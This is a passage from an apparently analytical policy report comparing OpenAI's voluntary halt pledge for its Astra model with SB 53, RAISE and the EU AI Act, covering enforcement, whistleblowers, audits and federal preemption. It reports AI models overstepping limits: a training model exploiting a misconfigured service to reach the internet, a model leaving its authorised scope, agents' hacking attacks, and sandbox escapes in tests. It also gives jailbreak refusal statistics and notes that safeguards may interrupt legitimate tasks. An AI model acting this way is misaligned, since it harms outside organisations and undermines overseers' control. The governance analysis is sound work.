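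OpenAI confirmed the capability on September 1 in its *Path to Astra* (2026). One internal test used 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

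Confirmation came 25 days after the first warning, the same interval as in the example run. OpenAI began the rollout two days later. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders. The company warned that safeguards on the general version might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

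OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help that used jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, and other safeguards, such as monitoring, must catch the prohibited requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

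#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

OpenAI slowed Astra's development considerably but did not announce a complete halt. Whether it kept its promise depends first on when Astra "reached" Critical. If that happened on September 1, the strengthened controls were already in place, but if it happened on August 7, the company had to halt development until it had specified adequate standards.

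One argument for the earlier date is OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High because it could not rule out that level. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes this as a precaution the company has taken before. The same approach would have put Astra at Critical on August 7.

OpenAI could argue that it specified the standards that day, since its announcement referred to strengthened requirements and it paused only the work that fell short of them. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standards or have an outsider approve them. On a literal reading, the halt could therefore have begun and ended within hours. Critics who read the pledge as requiring working safeguards would ask whether all the activities that continued already had them. OpenAI's statement suggests that they all did, but outsiders can't confirm this.

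OpenAI restarted the large training run intended for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. If so, the restart was consistent with the pledge, which requires standards for training a Critical model but does not forbid training one.

#### Which steps the law required

The table compares OpenAI's main steps with its voluntary framework and with the law. It assumes that Astra was above the compute thresholds and that OpenAI planned to sell it in the EU.

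| Step | Preparedness Framework | Law or Code |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning on August 7 | No duty before a major deployment | No duty |
| Stricter controls and monitoring during development | Required for a model likely to reach Critical | Required by the Code to the extent appropriate to the risk; SB 53 sets no minimum |
| Pause in work that fell short of the controls | Required if Astra had reached Critical and no standards existed | Probably required by the Code if the risk was unacceptable |
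| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No specific duty | Same as above |
| Adequate safeguards before release | Required | Required by the Code, and by SB 53 through OpenAI's legal framework |
| Public account of risks at release | Required | Required by SB 53 |

The statutes alone therefore explain little of what OpenAI did in August. SB 53 became important at release, when it required a transparency report and compliance with the legal framework. In the EU, Measure 4.2 of the Code, which bars developers from proceeding when a risk is unacceptable, may have required some of the same pauses, but OpenAI explained them by citing the Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face attack.

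The August 7 warning went further than the framework or the law required. OpenAI published it the day after reaching an unconfirmed conclusion. If the example developer did the same, officials would hear about the result on day 21, whereas under SB 53 they might have to wait for a quarterly summary. However, a company that publishes one such warning has no obligation to do so for its next model.

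### Safety cases and later pauses

After Astra, OpenAI introduced safety cases into its training process. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases are structured arguments that come from safety-critical industries and usually concern whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI applies the idea before a model is ready to deploy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safety reviews before each stage from research to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, the company now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow releases. In the example, a developer with this policy would have to justify continuing the run after day 45. Under current state laws, its staff could carry on unless its framework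 required otherwise.

OpenAI also disclosed a longer stop. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. A stop of that length would move the end of the example run from day 87 to day 98 and idle the chips for about 26 million chip-hours, worth about $53 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

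The September stop followed a containment failure, and OpenAI did not attribute it to a model reaching a new capability threshold. Nor did it give that reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A framework that requires action only at a set level of capability could miss both problems, because a model can become more dangerous by behaving worse without becoming more capable.

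IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a system called Control Room to stop research workloads faster, and that it can end a workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes a promise to halt much easier to keep, though staff still have to decide when to give the order.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide rule that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). The first test would be whether a developer can monitor its models well enough. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from losing out commercially.

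To prepare reliably for a threshold, a developer needs to know it is approaching one. OpenAI suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a rough guide to the model's general intelligence. Developers can calculate it at every checkpoint with little compute. But a general measure might not have revealed the example model's biological ability on day 20, so developers would still need tests for specific abilities. OpenAI also acknowledged that measures of intelligence do not show whether people can control a model.

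### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

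An embedded evaluator could learn about the day-45 result almost immediately, but granting access alone would not oblige the developer to act on the evaluator's advice. The agreement between them would determine whom the evaluator could tell.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei wrote that it also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. These self-supervision measures could make a broken promise easier to detect, but they do not set a common capability threshold or a rule on when to stop training.

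Amodei then proposed legislation in November. His principles include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He described Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and said the company hoped to formalise this over time. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This commitment is broader than a promise to pause at a particular threshold, but much harder to apply because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

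### How the promises compare with the law

The table lists the companies' voluntary promises alongside the legal rules. The entries for the state laws depend heavily on what a developer puts in its statutory framework.

| Point | Voluntary promises | SB 53 and RAISE | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability level the company chooses | More than 10^26 operations, then the developer's own thresholds | More than 10^25 operations, then the signatory's own tiers |
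| Timing | OpenAI starts work when a crossing looks likely | Set by the framework; summaries every three months by default | At trigger points, and when an unacceptable risk is foreseeable |
| Recipient of notice | Company leaders and board; the public at major releases | State office in confidence; the public at deployment | AI Office, mainly through framework updates and Model Reports |
| Required action | OpenAI: safeguards, and a halt at Critical until it specifies standards. Anthropic: a pause subject to conditions | Whatever the framework promises | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
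| Freedom to change | Largely unrestricted | Unrestricted, but the developer must publish and justify material changes within 30 days | The framework must stay state of the art and updates go to the AI Office |

Voluntary promises can apply before state laws do. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. On day 20, the state laws may not yet cover the example model, but a company with OpenAI's policy would already have promised to begin work on safeguards.

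In another respect, the laws set a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A plausible attack that could kill 500 people would fall below that threshold but far above the 50 deaths SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk. OpenAI recognised the difference and used the lower figures in its legal framework.

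The voluntary promises of both Anthropic and OpenAI let the company take rivals' behaviour into account. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE excuses a company from its statutory framework because a competitor is less careful, so a company that wants such an exception has to write it into the framework, where the public can see it.

The Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt at the Critical level is the clearest example of a promise that goes further than state law. In the EU, it adds less for a company that has signed the Code, because of Measure 4.2. It could still add something if it required a halt when the company's own EU criteria treated the risk as acceptable.

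Even a promise outside the statutes has some legal effect, because a company that broke a voluntary halt clause and then claimed to be following it could violate the ban on misleading statements.

Once RAISE takes effect, loose wording in a legal framework, such as OpenAI's line about running lighter tests "from time to time", may not be detailed enough to comply. But more detail would not necessarily make a promise stricter, because a developer could explain at length how its executives decide whether to continue and still leave the decision to them.

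OpenAI could make its halt pledge enforceable in California by copying the clause into the Frontier Governance Framework and extending that document to cover models in development.

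## Enforcement and how a breach would come to light

If OpenAI copied its halt pledge into its legal framework and then ignored it, California could fine the company at most $1 million for the violation. New York's limits are slightly higher, and the EU's limits for a large company are hundreds of times higher. In all three places, an authority would have to find out what had happened inside the company before imposing a fine.

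### The penalties

The California Legislature attached SB 53's penalty to four failures by a large frontier developer: not publishing or sending a required document in compliant form, making a prohibited misleading statement, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not complying with its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The New York State Legislature copied the list into RAISE but allowed up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. (New York's AI office can levy the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement itself.)

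In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fines, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The table assumes that the example developer has annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Rule | Maximum | Share of revenue | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
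| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | About 26 minutes |
| RAISE, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | About 26 minutes |
| RAISE, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | About 79 minutes |
| AI Act | $600 million | 3% | About 11 days |

Suppose the developer's framework says "We will pause training", but the developer keeps training after day 45. On the earlier assumptions, a 28-day pause would have left about $134 million of chip time unused, or $4.8 million a day. The maximum California penalty for one violation equals the value of about five hours of that time.

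The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which neither statute defines. If each of the 42 days from day 45 to day 87 counted separately, California could seek $42 million and New York $124 million. The company would argue that it committed only one violation, because it made one decision that broke one promise. In New York, it could add that the penalty for a missing disclosure statement applies "for each day" while the general penalty omits those words, which makes a daily count hard to defend there.

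The maximum EU fine is large enough to affect the company's decision. If the AI Act required the company to stop training and the fine for continuing was $600 million, continuing would cost more on average than the $134 million pause once the chance of that fine exceeded about 22%. With a smaller fine, the chance would have to be higher. This comparison leaves out whatever the company gains by launching a month earlier, which could exceed the cost of the idle chips.

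### Developers below the revenue line

Both state laws require smaller frontier developers to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Neither law penalises them for breaking these duties, because the penalty sections cover only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law in either state without risking a penalty under it.

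SB 53 penalises only large developers, and its revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold very little can fall outside the penalties. California might try its unfair competition law instead, since SB 53 leaves other remedies in place, but the company would argue that legislators deliberately limited penalties to large developers.

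The AI Act has no such gap. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the €15 million maximum fine is more than 3% of turnover, so smaller providers face a larger maximum fine in proportion to their size.

### What the state offices can see

Anyone can notice if a developer sells a model without a transparency report. It is harder to detect that the example developer kept training during a promised pause, because the evidence consists of internal messages, computing records and what a few dozen employees remember.

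Neither state law authorizes its office to enter a company or test a model. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public, but outsiders would not know about the day-45 result. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under general investigative powers once there is a reason to investigate.

California's Attorney General may not see the most useful filing, the quarterly summary of internal-use risk. SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision leaves out the summaries. Access to the summaries is limited to people with a need to know, which might include a prosecutor, but the statute doesn't settle this. New York addressed this by telling its office to consider sending the summaries to the Attorney General.

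### California's whistleblower rules

SB 53 protects some of the employees who could report a hidden breach. A "covered employee" is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes the biologist who ran the day-45 test, but probably not an engineer who uses the checkpoint for coding and notices that training never paused. The definition mentions only employees, so contractors and outside evaluators may fall outside it.

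The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is important on day 45, when the company may not have broken any law. It also covers the day-20 checkpoint, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The company could argue that a checkpoint in secure storage poses no specific danger. An employee would have a better case with evidence that hundreds of colleagues could question the model without monitoring.

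A covered employee may take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, journalists or the EU's AI Office.

California also has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of law to public bodies. SB 53 leaves it in force for all employees. The coding engineer could therefore be protected for reporting a broken promise to pause, since breaking the framework violates SB 53, but might not be protected for reporting an alarming test result if the company had complied with every rule.

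An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. The employee must show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief, such as keeping the employee in the job, and must consider how the case might discourage colleagues from speaking. These rules apply to frontier developers of every size, so employees have a remedy against a small developer even where the state cannot penalize it.

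Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes one a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with anyone a report accuses. A quarterly schedule is slow compared with a training run. If the directors had their last briefing on day 45, the next might come three months later, well after training ended on day 87.

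### Whistleblowers in New York and the EU

RAISE contains no whistleblower section, so it requires neither an anonymous channel nor a notice telling staff about their rights. Employees in New York must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to employers generally. It is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it protects any employee, and some independent contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's activity violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The coding engineer could rely on it without having a safety job.

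The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. An employee in San Francisco could use the whistleblower tool to send the Office the day-45 result, but might find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

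### The Commission's information requests

Unlike the state offices, the Commission can demand answers from a company without going to court. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to produce documents and any further information needed to show compliance, including with the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

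The Commission first used this power in late August 2026. (Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to August 24, and Mondaq to August 29.) More than thirty companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Some requests covered copyright and summaries of training data, and others covered safety, security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor models already on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

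Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that all the companies had replied by November 9 and that the Commission was analysing their answers. On November 6, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the two companies had changed their practices.

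Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission was asking again because it still lacked an overall picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. These incidents affected outsiders. A test result that stayed inside the company would be much harder for the Commission to discover.

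The Commission may also choose not to investigate. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. The official said the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. This is narrower than the Commission's guidelines, under which the duties run from the start of the large training run. The remark doesn't replace the guidelines, but if it reflects how the AI Office will use its resources, the example developer faces little risk of Commission enforcement on day 45 as long as the model stays contained.

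The Office is preparing to rely less on companies' own accounts. It is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests could check a company's claims about a model's abilities, but to test a checkpoint during training, the Office would still need to know that it existed and get access to it.

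### Audits

A routine audit can reveal a breach even if no employee comes forward and no agency becomes suspicious. An auditor with access to the example developer's computing records could quickly tell whether the chips stopped on day 45. California's legislators removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and RAISE doesn't have one.

Illinois's SB 315 would introduce audits from 2028. Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, concerned who might carry out such checks. SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models whose developers chose to apply. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill would have required frontier developers to have their training decisions audited, but both would have made audits required by other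 laws more trustworthy.

An annual audit might find the breach months after the run had finished, although a company that expected the audit would have more reason to keep its promise. If the auditor only compares the company's conduct with its framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

### Enforcement by the states

The largest state case so far is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents, which does not depend on SB 53's penalties. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models "during model testing and development" as well as after release. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had notified the affected organisations.

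The suit that followed in November relies on older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office said that the attacks it knew about "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. So even with a subpoena, the state sued without knowing the full extent of the problem.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to bar OpenAI temporarily from further frontier work unless outsiders oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would restrict development directly, which no provision of SB 53 or RAISE does.

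California's first reports under SB 53 are due from January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. The incident report may contain little, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and a capability result such as the one on day 45 does not count as an incident. The employee report could be more revealing, because staff can report dangers that the company has no duty to disclose. New York's first annual report is due from January 2028, and its office can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

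### Federal preemption

As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces SB 53 or RAISE. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court would still need a federal statute or a constitutional ground to set a state law aside.

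xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency lacks the power to do this.

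Federal pressure can work without legal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate.

#### What Congress might remove

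Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

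Those three areas cover most of SB 53 and RAISE. Risk transparency would probably include frameworks, transparency reports and the quarterly summaries. California could argue that its duties are not "new" because they were in force before the bill. Developers would answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal rules. If the developers won, the example developer's promise to pause would become an ordinary public statement again.

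The bill preserves generally applicable law, so suits like California's could continue. Whistleblower protection would also remain because it is not among the three areas in Section 9(b), although an employee could no longer report a violation of duties that had ceased to apply. EU law would be unaffected.

Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would turn the clause into a floor, so that state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one. It may be hard to tell which state laws qualify, because someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than a 15-day federal deadline would be, but a state law without audits might look weaker overall than a federal law with them.

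Her version has better prospects in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte. The new text would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. But Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

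Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, made the industry's case for a single rule at a December 1 debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He argued that conflicting state requirements burden companies that operate nationwide, especially smaller ones. This argument is weaker for SB 53 and RAISE, which share most of their wording and penalise only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected to freezing state law while the technology changes.

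SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore limit what the developer has to tell California.

### Whether modest fines are enough

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that the fine only has to make companies publish honest documents, which customers, investors and journalists can then use to put pressure on them. California's legislators found that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. On this view, a $1 million penalty is ample, because writing a quarterly summary should cost a large developer far less. Much heavier fines might also backfire, because a company is liable only for the promises in its framework and would have more reason to promise little.

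But the public can react only to what it knows. On day 46, customers cannot leave the example developer over its decision to keep training, because the company has announced nothing. The first document about the decision might be a confidential summary that only officials read.

Critics would add that small penalties after the fact are an unusually weak check on decisions made during training, because those decisions are expensive to get right and easy to hide. By the time a court ruled on a missed pause, the company could have finished the training run and sold the model for a year. SB 53's penalty section provides for monetary penalties and does not mention orders to stop.

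Defenders can point out that SB 53 leaves other laws in place. California and Florida have both asked courts for orders against OpenAI that could cost the company far more than $1 million. Documents written for SB 53 could help in such cases by showing what a company knew and had promised, and a developer must keep the unredacted versions for five years. But both states went to court after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations. In the example nobody has been harmed, so a nuisance claim would be much harder to bring, and the state would first have to learn of the test.

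To make a developer keep an expensive promise during training, a state would need both a penalty that grows with the company's revenue and regular checks of its computing records. The Commission can fine a company 3% of its turnover, but it still learned of some incidents from the newspapers, so higher fines alone would not be enough. In California, a company certain to be caught would still save money by paying $1 million instead of pausing for a month. Modest fines can probably enforce inexpensive duties, such as filing a summary on time.
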